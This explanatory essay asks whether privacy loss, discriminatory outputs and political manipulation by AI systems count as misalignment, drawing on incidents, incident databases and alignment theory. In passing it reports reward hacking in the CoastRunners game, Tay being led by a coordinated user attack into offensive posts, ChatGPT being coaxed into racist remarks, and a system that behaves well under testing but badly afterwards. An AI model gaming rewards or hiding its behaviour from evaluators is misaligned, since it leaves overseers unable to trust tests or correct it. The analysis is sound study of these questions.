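# Privacy loss, discriminatory outputs and political manipulation by AI systems, and whether they count as misalignment

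## The three harms, and the terms needed to discuss them

AI systems have exposed people's personal information, treated job applicants differently by race and sex, and supplied false material for political propaganda. Few people dispute that these things happen, but they disagree about what kind of failure each one is. Some researchers call all three failures of alignment, the effort to make AI systems do, or try to do, what people want. Others attribute them to misuse (harm a person causes with a system that works as designed), to ordinary error, or to the institutions that decide where and how to use the systems. The answer affects who should act, since a model's developer is responsible for faults in its training and an employer is responsible for faults in its hiring policy.

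### What each harm is

Privacy loss occurs when information about a person reaches someone or is used for a purpose that the person neither agreed to nor expected. Researchers at the University of Washington built MegaFace, a database of over 4 million facial images for training face-recognition software, partly from old photographs on the photo-sharing site Flickr. In 2019, New York Times reporters traced pictures of young children in the database to the people who had posted them, many of whom were the children's parents. *Data Privacy and Foundation Models* (King and Saade, 2026) reports that none of the people who posted the pictures knew companies were training commercial systems on them.

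The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity can explain how the families lost privacy even though their photographs were already public. On this view, privacy holds as long as information flows by the norms of the setting in which people shared it, and a commercial training set has different norms from a family album on Flickr. Personal data doesn't have to be secret under European law either. The General Data Protection Regulation defines it as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The word "identifiable" means this can include a post under a pseudonym if somebody could work out who wrote it.

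An AI system discriminates when it treats people worse, or describes them less favorably, because of a trait such as race or sex. According to the AI Incident Database's *Enterprise AI systems* listing, Amazon reportedly developed an experimental tool between 2014 and 2017 to score job applicants and trained it on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. Reuters reported in 2018 that the tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's".

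That tool's scores informed a decision, but an output can also do harm just by demeaning a group. King and Saade separate "decisional" harms, such as a lost opportunity, from "dignitary" harms, which damage a person's standing or sense of self. Their example of a dignitary harm is that major American models still associate speakers of African American English with old negative stereotypes. The two kinds of harm need different measurements. For jobs or loans, a researcher can compare how often each group is accepted, though which gap counts as unfair depends on the fairness measure. Demeaning outputs have no acceptance rates to compare, so somebody has to judge which outputs are demeaning.

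Political manipulation needs more care, because much of politics is people trying to change each other's minds. In November 2025, apparently AI-generated videos showed voters from Kosovo's diaspora arriving at airports and backing the politician Albin Kurti, and similar videos in December showed diaspora voters opposing him. Both cases appear in *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), a survey of new records in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported harms.

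*Online Manipulation* (2019), by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Nissenbaum, offers one account of how such material differs from persuasion. In their account, persuasion gives people reasons or incentives that they can see and weigh, while manipulation is hidden influence that deliberately exploits a weakness in how someone decides, without the person noticing. The airport videos count as manipulation if their makers meant viewers to take the people in them for real travellers. A clear label reading "AI-generated" would remove much of what was hidden. The distinction doesn't depend on the size of the effect, so a chatbot that uses accurate, open argument is persuading people even if it changes many minds, and a concealed slant is manipulative even if it sways hardly anybody.

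The account has two problems. A relative who uses guilt to get their way hides nothing, yet most people would call that manipulative. The definition also requires intent, which makes it hard to apply to a chatbot whose political slant nobody planned. Either such a slant is some other kind of wrong, or one has to ascribe intentions to software, and whether to do so is also part of the debate over alignment.

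### How a language model is made, and what an agent adds

Most recent research on these harms concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer has the model predict each next word or part of a word in an enormous quantity of mostly public text, and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. Developers seldom disclose all their sources, but King and Saade list scraped websites, content licensed from sites such as Reddit, the user data of large platforms and people's chats with chatbots. Text collected at this scale inevitably includes personal data unless developers take steps to keep it out.

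The next stage is post-training, in which people or other models rate sample answers and the developer adjusts the weights to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. This turns a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests. The system prompt comes last. It is a set of standing instructions that a developer or business places before the user's first message. It doesn't change the weights, so a bank and a political campaign can use the same model for quite different purposes by writing different prompts.

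An agent is a model that acts through tools such as web search, email or files. A chatbot without tools can reveal only what is in its weights or the conversation, while an agent can also reveal what it finds in an inbox or on a company server, and can change things there. In another case that Atherton lists, an agent inside Meta reportedly gave advice in March 2026 that exposed sensitive data to employees who were not authorised to see it.

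### Four parties with different wishes

Any case involves up to four parties. The developer trains the model or builds the system. A deploying business puts it into a product or an office. The user operates it. A third party neither built nor used the system but may still be affected by it, as the children in MegaFace were. One organisation can be two of these parties. OpenAI, for example, both develops ChatGPT and runs it as a service.

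These parties can want conflicting things. A January 2026 record in Atherton's survey concerns Eightfold AI, whose hiring tools allegedly scored job applicants for employers in secret. Eightfold is the developer, the employer is the deploying business, a recruiter who reads the scores is the user, and the applicant is the third party. An employer has reason to want a quick ranking that it need not explain, while an applicant has reason to want to know that a score exists and to correct it if it rests on a mistake. Applicants could still object to being scored in secret even if the tool worked exactly as employers wished. The phrase "what people want" in the definition of alignment therefore does not specify which people.

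### What "documented" can mean

Writers call harms "documented" on the basis of very different kinds of evidence. A recorded incident can establish that something happened at least once. The Kosovo records, for example, indicate that somebody made such videos, but they cannot show how many viewers believed them or whether anyone voted differently.

In a laboratory test, the researcher controls what goes into the system. King and Saade report research in which language models handling mortgage applications recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones. Because only race differed, race explains the gap. Incident reports can rarely show this. But no real applicant is refused a loan in such a test, and a real lender might use another model or other instructions, or have a loan officer make the final decision. A test designed to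 force a bad answer out of a model measures its capability, meaning what it can be made to do. Researchers need to use ordinary requests to measure its propensity, meaning what it tends to do when nobody is trying to bring about the harm.

A field experiment uses random assignment in a real-world setting. For a study published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, with names assigned at random. Résumés with typically white names drew about 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names. Researchers call this design a correspondence audit. The experiment measured real employers' choices, but only in two cities and only up to the first callback, and it could not show why the employers chose as they did. Such experiments are harder to arrange for AI systems because outsiders seldom know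 which software an employer uses.

Some field evidence has no random assignment but does have a denominator, a count of all the occasions on which something could have gone wrong. Over six months, British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces at London railway stations with live face recognition, and the trial produced one false match and no arrests, according to a summary in the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news tracker run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). That is a very low error rate, but it leaves out any wanted person whom the cameras missed, and a single error cannot show whether errors fall more often on one racial group. It also doesn't address objections to the scanning itself.

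### Incident databases and the MIT AI Risk Repository

Most general statements about how AI harms are growing rest on a few collections of news reports. One of these, the AI Incident Database, indexes "harms or near harms" from real deployments. Members of the public submit reports, and editors review them and look for more. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The database's numbering had reached at least 1,783 by early December 2026, judging by its *Large language model developers* listing.

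The OECD's count is about eleven times as high. Its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,660 entries on 5 December 2026. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that language models are used to classify events in news reports as incidents, which led to harm, hazards, which plausibly could, or unrelated. The hazards include many warnings, such as a speech by the head of MI6 about the risks of AI and an investor's forecast of human extinction. A single fall in the price of Bitcoin, caused partly by investors' fears about AI and encryption, appeared twice on 4 December, while the London trial, with half a million scans, is one entry.

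A third collection, the AIAAIC Repository, held more than 1,500 incidents and issues in 2024. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) used it to derive nine classes of harm and 69 subclasses. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) also drew on the repository, sorting 202 privacy and ethical incidents by cause, by responsible party and by who brought them to light.

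None of these totals measures how common a harm is. The AI Incident Database's count, for example, depends partly on where its compiler searches. Atherton, who compiled its 148 new records for May to July 2026, checked Kosovo's local press after reports of manipulated media around the country's election, then searched for earlier cases that the international news had missed. Of the 25 records grouped under political influence in that batch, 14 concern Kosovo, which has about 1.6 million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as frequencies. In May, Atherton noted that searches of Balkan news had also contributed heavily to the previous batch of 109 records.

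Many incidents never reach a journalist. Abercrombie and colleagues point out that developers and deploying businesses have little incentive to report their own failures, and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) treats the AI Incident Database's figures as a likely undercount because they depend on media reports. The three harms are also unusually hard to notice. A rejected applicant does not see how the software scored the others, and hidden influence works only on people who have not spotted it. The counts also lack a denominator, so a rise from 233 incidents to 362 could mean that AI became more dangerous, that more people used it, or that reporters took more interest. The OECD notes that incidents have lately fallen as a share of all AI news. Each record also counts once, whether it concerns one person or a million.

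The MIT AI Risk Repository collects risks that other people have written about, whether or not they have happened, so a harm that appears often in it is one that many authors worry about. To build it, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2024) searched academic databases for published lists of AI risks, asked experts for others, and copied each risk into a single database with quotations and page numbers. It began in August 2024 with about 770 risks from 43 documents (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *Repository Update*, 2025) and now has more than 1,700 from 74 (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*).

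The Repository classifies every risk by cause (human or AI, intended or not, before or after deployment) and by subject, in seven domains with 24 subdomains. The three harms fall in three different domains: leaks of sensitive information under privacy and security, unequal treatment under discrimination and toxicity, and political influence campaigns under malicious actors. Misalignment has a subdomain in another domain, for AI "pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". But the MIT AI Risk Initiative's definition of that subdomain also covers conduct that conflicts with "ethical standards", so it could include a hiring tool that marks down women.

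The labels that real cases get under this scheme depend a lot on who or what assigns them. An automated classification of 988 incidents, on the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, put 115 under unfair discrimination, 76 under privacy and security, and 84 under disinformation, surveillance and influence. It tagged 42% of all the incidents as intentional. A separate run, in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, tagged 51% of about 1,200 incidents (a total implied by its figures) as intentional, though newer cases may explain part of the gap. Human experts do not agree closely either. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that when two reviewers independently rated the severity of harm in the same ten incidents, their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

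The label for cause matters most to the dispute over alignment. The classification of 988 incidents lists AI as the main cause in 699 and humans in 281. Under its definitions, harmful content counts as caused by AI, while a poor choice of training data counts as caused by humans. Amazon's hiring tool could fit either category, because it produced a bad ranking from badly chosen data. Assigning such a case to one cause means taking a side in the dispute.

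There are three views on whether these harms count as misalignment. The first is that a system that leaks private data, discriminates or manipulates is misaligned because it fails to do what people, including third parties, want. The second is that alignment concerns only what a system is trying to do, so a system that makes an error while pursuing the right goal, or obeys a bad request, has failed in some other way. The third is that the institutions that build, buy and deploy these systems are the main cause of the harms, and that arguing about the model draws attention away from those institutions.

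## The case for calling these harms failures of alignment

People who hold the broad view call leaks and slurs misalignment because they result from the gap between what developers wanted and what they trained the model to do. Developers wanted a useful assistant, not slurs or phone numbers, but they trained the model to predict text because they knew how to do that on a huge scale. In pretraining, a model scores as well for correctly predicting a slur as for correctly predicting a line of a recipe, and it also scores well for putting the right phone number after somebody's name.

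In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) called the training objective of OpenAI's GPT-3 "misaligned" because predicting the next word on a web page is different from following a user's instructions "helpfully and safely". They took users' intentions to include unstated wishes, such as that the model stay truthful and avoid bias. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) had already traced harmful content, deception and manipulation to "accidental misspecification", in which a designer builds something other than what they intended, for instance by choosing the wrong training data.

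If a wrong objective causes the harm, a better one should reduce it. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors to write and rank answers, then trained GPT-3 to produce the kinds of answer they preferred. The contractors preferred the answers of a retrained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original with 175 billion. When prompts asked for respectful language, the retrained models produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but they were not significantly better on two standard tests of social bias. Perhaps the contractors' rankings were a poor stand-in for fairness, which would make this another case of a wrong objective. But any failed remedy could be explained this way, so the argument needs an independent way to tell when the objective is to blame.

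### Helpful, honest and harmless

A widely used standard for assistants comes from Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), which defines an AI as aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless". A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at any task that isn't harmful. An honest one gives accurate information and doesn't mislead people, including about its own abilities. A harmless one refuses to assist in dangerous acts and is not "offensive or discriminatory, either directly or through subtext or bias". Under this definition, an AI that discriminates is misaligned, and so is a chatbot that deceives voters, because it isn't honest. The paper's notes on harmlessness don't mention personal data, but a leak that hurts somebody presumably counts as a harm too.

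Askell and colleagues chose such a wide definition partly because it lets examiners test a model with almost any challenge they can think of. In an appendix, they define alignment more generally as the degree of overlap between the ways two agents rank outcomes. An AI would be maximally aligned with a person if its only desire were to see that person's desires satisfied. Since any two people disagree about something, no AI could be maximally aligned with both.

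The appendix also allows that a maximally aligned AI could still do harm because of a false belief or a lack of ability. This fits awkwardly with the shorter definition's demand for accurate information. A chatbot that aims only to help but gives the wrong dose of a medicine fails that demand, yet it could be fully aligned by the appendix's account. The appendix restates all three criteria in terms of what the assistant will "always try" to do, which is close to the rival view that alignment concerns only what a system is trying to do. However, researchers still often use "alignment" to mean harm prevention in general. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes the core question of current safety work on alignment as how to prevent an AI system from causing harm.

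### What happens to a good that the objective omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a mathematical model to explain why a system would damage something its objective leaves out, rather than leave it alone. In the model, a person cares about several goods and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so once they are fully used, more of one good means less of another. Each good also has a minimum level below which it cannot fall. The person gives the system an objective that rises with some of the goods and ignores at least one. The system can change all the goods, and it does so until its objective is as high as possible.

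They prove that if this process settles anywhere, every omitted good ends at its floor. Suppose it settled with an omitted good still above the floor. The system could lower that good slightly without reducing its score and use the freed resources to increase a good that the objective counts. Its score would rise, so it had not reached the highest possible score. The argument requires only that the system be indifferent to the omitted good, not hostile to it.

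Their own example is a content recommendation system with four goods, but two are enough to show the effect. Let *e* be user engagement and *w* be community well-being, neither of which can fall below zero. The developer values the sum, *e* + *w*. Because users' attention is limited, *e*² + *w*² can be at most 100. Well-being is hard to measure, so the developer tells the system to maximise *e* alone.

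| Engagement (*e*) | Well-being (*w*) | Total value (*e* + *w*) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

As the system moves down the table, the total at first rises with engagement, so a developer who checked early would think the objective was good. Past the midpoint, each gain in engagement reduces well-being by more than the gain is worth, and the last 0.4 of engagement reduces well-being by 2.8.

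The loss here is modest because well-being can't fall below zero. A second theorem covers larger losses, in cases where going too far in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or bad. The system then pushes the total below any given level, provided the omitted good's floor is low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study remedies. The system could hold the omitted goods constant, which is hard when there are many and nobody has a full list. Alternatively, a person could keep revising the objective, for example by telling the system to stop when engagement reaches 7.07.

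The model suits a recommendation system better than a chatbot. A chatbot can usually withhold a stranger's phone number with very little loss to its other goals, so privacy doesn't have to compete with them for a scarce resource. The case for calling a leak misalignment then rests on the simpler point that the objective ignored privacy. The model also includes only one person, so if that person is a developer who doesn't care about the privacy of third parties, its disappearance doesn't count as a loss.

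### Whether the system could have done better

In *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, the philosopher Dung (2023) proposes a test for telling a misaligned system from one that is merely bad at its job. A system is misaligned if its goals differ from the ones its designers intended, and it has a "goal", in his undemanding sense, whenever attributing one helps people predict, understand or control its behaviour. A crude chess program that loses to mediocre players isn't misaligned, because it aims to win but lacks the skill. To show that a bad output is due to misalignment, one therefore has to rule out a lack of ability.

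Dung thinks ChatGPT's failures may reflect misalignment rather than a lack of ability. In January 2023, it still stated falsehoods with confidence and would make racist remarks if a user asked it to pretend. Fluent text is no harder to write without racism, and a more capable model may even do worse, because it can pick up subtle racist associations in its training text that a weaker model would miss. Small changes to a prompt can also improve the answers, which suggests that the model already had the ability to give better ones. Dung's other example is an agent that OpenAI trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It learned to circle one spot hitting targets, crashing as it went, and scored more than it could have by racing.

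The points about difficulty and capability apply well to Amazon's hiring tool. Ignoring the word "women's" takes no skill, and a less capable program might never have found the pattern. The evidence from prompts is less convincing. One prompt that Dung cites tells the model to think step by step. The model can build on the steps it writes, so the prompt may add ability as well as reveal it. Users were trying to elicit the racist remarks, so the remarks show what ChatGPT could be made to do but little about how it ordinarily behaves. Dung counts them as misalignment because OpenAI did not want ChatGPT to express prejudice at all.

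Microsoft's chatbot Tay raised the same difficulty in 2016. Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) explains that the company built Tay to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24, filtered and stress-tested it, and released it on Twitter, expecting it to improve by interacting with more people. Within 24 hours, a group of users exploited a weakness in a coordinated attack that led Tay to post what the company called "wildly inappropriate and reprehensible" material, and Microsoft took it offline. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, Tay first parroted users and then generated racially charged remarks of its own.

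Microsoft's explanation includes both misuse (the attack) and ordinary error (a "critical oversight" in preparing for it). The broad view adds that Tay learned from what users sent it, while Microsoft wanted it to learn only from the good part. This fits the remarks Tay generated better than the ones it parroted, since repeating a user's words is closer to copying than to learning. The three descriptions are compatible. The attackers could exploit Tay because this mismatch already existed.

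### Misaligned with whom

Dung measures alignment against the designers' wishes, so a chatbot that deceives voters is aligned if its designers want them deceived. He treats the harm as part of a larger "problem of beneficial AI". LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, instead defines alignment in a way that includes the people affected. The idea comes from economics, where a "principal" is someone who delegates a task to an agent that may not serve their interests. For LaCroix, an AI system's principals can include people who are affected by it but never chose it. A system can be misaligned because its objective is a poor stand-in for the real aim, because people can't check what it is doing, or because it serves some principals at the expense of others.

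Predictive policing combines these problems. The stated aim is to reduce crime, but the software predicts where crime will occur from records of past arrests, which are a better measure of where police have been active than of where crimes happened. Heavily policed neighbourhoods therefore get more patrols, which make more arrests, which go into the next round of predictions. The residents are the least able to correct the system. A police department might be satisfied with the same software, and LaCroix accepts that a model can be well aligned relative to one principal and misaligned relative to another. The paper concludes that alignment is fundamentally a matter of governance, so it shares the broad view's diagnosis but locates the remedy in institutions.

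Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, group the same harms under "safety" rather than "alignment". Their "Safety Conception" is that research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI. Under this definition, work on bias and privacy belongs in the same field as work on catastrophes. They argue that a narrower definition would separate problems with a common cause, such as hate speech and bomb-making instructions, which language models produce because of what was in their pretraining text. They would like AI companies to stop running separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

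The proposal defines safety rather than alignment, so someone could accept all of it and still say that a biased hiring tool is unsafe but not misaligned. The practical benefits of studying these harms together are therefore weak evidence that "misalignment" is the right name for them.

### Whether every defect counts

An obvious objection is that the term "misalignment" becomes too broad. If it covers any behaviour that people don't want, then a spam filter that blocks a legitimate email is misaligned, and the word means no more than "faulty". *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (2020) dismisses alignment theory on these grounds, calling a theory that can't set limits to its subject "inevitably vacuous".

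A loose definition also causes practical problems. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes harms caused by incompetence from harms caused by competence directed at the wrong goal, and points out that their remedies can conflict. Research that stops models from repeating misinformation also makes them more competent, so people worried about an AI takeover have a reason to oppose it. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) quotes a complaint that, because of financial incentives, "alignment work often turns into product development in disguise". A broad enough definition would let a company count anything that pleases its customers as alignment work.

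Defenders of the broad view reply that misalignment comes in degrees and that a system can be aligned with one party but not another. Dung holds that a ChatGPT that maximised negative ratings from people would be more misaligned than the real one, which is helpful, honest and harmless, though imperfectly. One expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said that a model "may be aligned to its user but not to society". On this view, one can say that Eightfold's tool, which allegedly scored job applicants in secret, served employers well and applicants badly, which is more informative than calling it misaligned.

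But neither half of the reply limits what counts as misalignment. The spam filter is still slightly misaligned. Relativity makes the problem worse, because everyone harmed by a product wishes it had behaved differently, so every harm is misalignment relative to its victim. Degrees also have to be measured, and LaCroix argues that this is impossible for complex social aims, since anyone who could reliably measure the misalignment could have used that measure to write a better objective. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, doubts that human values are stable enough to measure misalignment against, and expects much of the harm to come from interactions among many people and systems, where no single system need be misaligned.

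Dung's test of ability sets one limit on the broad view, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) suggests another. It argues that misalignment is more than a design error, because it is routinely impossible to state completely what people want, much as no contract can provide for every event. When a bug on a chat website shows one customer another's messages, the site has departed from its specification, and engineers can fix it by restoring the specified behaviour. Amazon's hiring tool, however, may have done just what its training rewarded by favouring résumés like those the company had received before. If the broad view is limited to harms that a system causes by doing well at its given objective, it covers the hiring tool and the model that completes a phone number, but not the website bug or the weak chess program. It also excludes a chatbot that deceives voters because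 a campaign told it to, unless the voters are among the people whose wishes count.

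## The case for keeping alignment to what a system is trying to do

People who hold the narrow view judge a system by what it is trying to do, which may differ from what it ends up doing. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2018 that an AI is aligned with the person it works for if it is trying to do what that person wants. He called this property "intent alignment" in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP. On this account, the stereotypical failure is an AI that wants the world to contain a lot of paperclips when humanity wants to flourish.

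Christiano compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who is doing their best. If the assistant buys apples because they think their employer likes them, but the employer prefers oranges, the assistant is still aligned, because they were trying to get what the employer wanted. An aligned AI could likewise misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a harmful side effect. Knowing more would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

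Defining alignment by what a system is trying to do separates intent from competence. A system that is trying to help should do less harm as its abilities improve, while one that is trying to do something else could do more. Christiano originally added that the problems left out of the definition were much less urgent. Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, objected that one of those problems was defending people's values against manipulation by AI systems. Christiano conceded that a definition shouldn't be used to rank research and regretted the remark about urgency, but he still wanted to discuss the problems separately. Someone can therefore deny that a harm is misalignment and still think it is very serious.

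Christiano also thinks it is a mistake to equate a system's motives with the objective its developers used to train it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet most people aren't trying to have as many children as possible. Proponents of the broad view often judge alignment by the training objective, as Ouyang and colleagues did when they called GPT-3's objective misaligned.

### The fear of confusion with company policy

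By 2022, companies were using alignment techniques to make chatbots inoffensive. In *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* (2022), Christiano worried that people who found such chatbots frustrating would turn against alignment research altogether. Christiano put the risk of an irreversible catastrophe from AI, such as human extinction, at 10–20%, and feared that a dispute over corporate policies would undermine efforts to prevent such a catastrophe.

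The post separates the question of whether developers can make a system do what they intend from the question of what they should intend. If researchers solved the technical problem, one company could let its chatbot give political opinions and another could forbid it. Customers could choose between them, and legislators could restrict both.

Some replies to the post offer anecdotal support for the worry. One commenter complained that alignment had become "forcing AI to express the correct politics". Another described a backlash against Stability AI after it removed sexually explicit images from its image generator's training data, and thought the backlash had pushed people towards training their own models.

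However, the post's examples of misalignment include systems that "say offensive things or help users break the law" when the company would prefer otherwise. A slur could therefore count as misalignment, but only if the developer wanted to prevent it. The 2018 definition is stricter, because one would also have to rule out an honest mistake by the system about what the company wanted.

Some people have a similar worry about the word "safety". *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024), an article on the news site Semafor, reports that one attendee at a meeting of a committee that advises the White House feared the word would become synonymous with what conservatives call "woke AI" if it covered content moderation as well as bioweapons. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of extinction from AI, told Semafor that preventing extinction and making bank loans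 fair are different problems and need different names.

Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, replied that AI safety had always included a wide range of issues and that it was the British government that had tried to narrow it. She added that addressing some of these issues, such as fraud against older people and the surveillance of workers, had support in both parties.

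The evidence for a partisan backlash against the term is thin, since it consists mainly of what a few people told a reporter. Google's image generator caused a controversy by depicting America's founding fathers as Black, but people would probably have objected to those pictures whatever researchers called their field. Even if a narrow term is politically wiser, that doesn't show that a biased model is trying to do the right thing.

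### Accidents, misuse and structure

If some of these harms aren't misalignment, they need other names. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, divide risks into accidents, misuse and structural risks. An accident happens when a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. One of their examples of misuse is making a deepfake (a realistic fake video, photo or recording) to disrupt politics. Structural risks come from how a technology changes people's circumstances and incentives, so they can arise even when the system works and nobody obviously misuses it. They include the erosion of privacy that could follow if AI makes personal data easier to collect, distribute and sell.

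Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish misuse, accidents and structural risks by asking what would have prevented the harm. Changing one malicious person's motives or access might have prevented misuse, and a more careful or skilful engineer might have prevented an accident. A risk is structural if it would have stayed much the same no matter which individual had acted differently.

Whether a harm looks like an accident or a structural problem can depend on how far back one traces its causes. After a fatal crash in 2018 involving one of Uber's self-driving cars, commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the system had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an overly sensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a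 new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting their unit. The crash looks more structural once one considers why they disabled the brake.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), a review of the evidence by 96 experts, also divides risks into three classes. Malicious use covers harm that people set out to do, malfunctions cover harm that users didn't intend, and systemic risks come from widespread deployment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) kept these classes but covered fewer risks.

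| Harm | Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019 | Bengio, 2025 | Bengio and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political manipulation | Misuse | Malicious use | Malicious use |
| Bias | Accident | Malfunction | Outside the scope |
| Privacy loss | Structural risk | Systemic risk | Outside the scope |

The three harms fall into three different categories in both 2019 and 2025, which suggests that they have different causes. But the 2025 edition puts bias in the same category as loss of control, the risk that proponents of the narrow view want to separate it from. Some of its classifications are also debatable. Its entry on privacy includes models that leak their training data, which looks like a malfunction, and people who use AI to infer sensitive facts about others, which looks like malicious use. The report also separates manipulation from political slant, because it counts a model's own bias towards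 certain political opinions as a malfunction.

The 2026 edition leaves out bias and privacy because its editors narrowed it to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, where the evidence is most uncertain. They meant it to complement other assessments of fairness and privacy, including one by a United Nations panel. The omission therefore doesn't support either side on whether bias is misalignment.

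Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) comes closer to Christiano's split, because it distinguishes misalignment from mistakes. It reserves "misalignment" for harm that an AI knowingly causes against its developer's intent. According to the paper, testing and other standard engineering should prevent most severe harm from mistakes, because no adversary is involved. By contrast, a system that knowingly works against its developers might behave well during a test and badly afterwards. Whether the two kinds of harm need different remedies is an empirical question, but if they do, engineers have a practical reason to keep the narrow term.

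### Several problems under one name

Peli Grietzer argued in 2024 that the confusion comes from assuming there is a single alignment problem. Grietzer's essay, which drew on internal writing by Tushita Jha at the AI Objectives Institute, lists six:

- avoiding a takeover by AI agents
- making AI reasoning intelligible to people
- making AI good at the tasks it is given
- protecting people's ability to direct their own lives
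- teaching AI agents what humans value
- making sure that AI has good long-term effects on society

Each of these problems is what some people mean by "the alignment problem", and treating one as central assumes a theory about how it relates to the others. Many mainstream researchers, for example, count better performance on tasks as progress in alignment, while people worried about a takeover dismiss it as ordinary product improvement relabelled as alignment. Grietzer thinks both groups should state how they expect better performance to affect the risk of takeover.

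This is a reason to use terms precisely, but not to reserve the word "alignment" for what a system is trying to do. Grietzer also doubts that the division of labour in Christiano's 2022 post can work, with engineers finding out how to give an AI any goal and others choosing the goal. Some values may be easy to teach by one training method and hard by another, so the choice of method could partly determine which values the AI learns. A chatbot's effects also depend on its system prompt, its interface and its users' habits, so good intentions in the model may not be enough.

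*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, which Jha co-wrote, groups uses of "alignment" under three ideals. Reliability at tasks concerns a model's measurable behaviour, good social effects concern the system in the setting where people use it, and avoiding a takeover concerns the outcome that a very capable AI would work towards. Worries about bias and persuasion mostly belong with social effects. The phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016 in research on takeover, so the narrow view has historical support, but other researchers have used the phrase more broadly for years.

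### The test applied to three cases

Suppose a language model completes a sentence about a private person with that person's real phone number. The narrow test hardly applies to a model that has only been pretrained. Christiano notes that it may be meaningless to ask whether an AI is aligned with someone it can't recognise, and a text predictor has no particular person to serve. A post-trained assistant does have a developer to serve, who presumably wants private numbers withheld. If the assistant can't tell a private number from a shop's, the leak is a mistake. If it can tell, knows the developer's wishes and still gives out the number in reply to an ordinary request, it may not be trying to do what the developer wants.

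A harmful output counts as misalignment only if it comes from an ordinary request, because tricking a system into producing it shows only what the system can do. *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones* calls it "silly" to hold a developer responsible for biased text that a user has tricked a chatbot into producing.

The two views differ most clearly on Amazon's hiring tool. The broad view counts it as misaligned because it did well at the wrong objective. On the narrow view, a tool that only matches patterns in résumés isn't trying to serve Amazon or to thwart it, so the skewed score was an accident that resulted from a mistake by the people who chose the data.

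A language model that scores résumés is a harder case, because it may be able to explain why employers shouldn't penalise women and still score them lower. If the gap disappears when the prompt asks for equal treatment, the model may have been wrong about what the employer wanted. If the gap remains, the model may be unable to keep gender from affecting its scores, or it may not be trying to, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which. If the employer wanted to hire fewer women, a model that scored women lower to comply would be aligned with the employer.

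A bot that persuades voters because a campaign asked it to is trying to do what its operator wants, so any harm it does is misuse. Better alignment could make such misuse worse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, but that other approaches could in principle avoid this. The paper is about future AI with general intelligence, but a bot that follows instructions reliably is also more useful to a dishonest campaign.

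If the bot's designer had forbidden political deception, the bot would be aligned under Christiano's 2018 definition, which is relative to the operator, but not under his 2022 definition, which is relative to the designer. The narrow view therefore also has to specify whose wishes count, and neither definition includes the voters' wishes.

### Whether a language model tries to do anything

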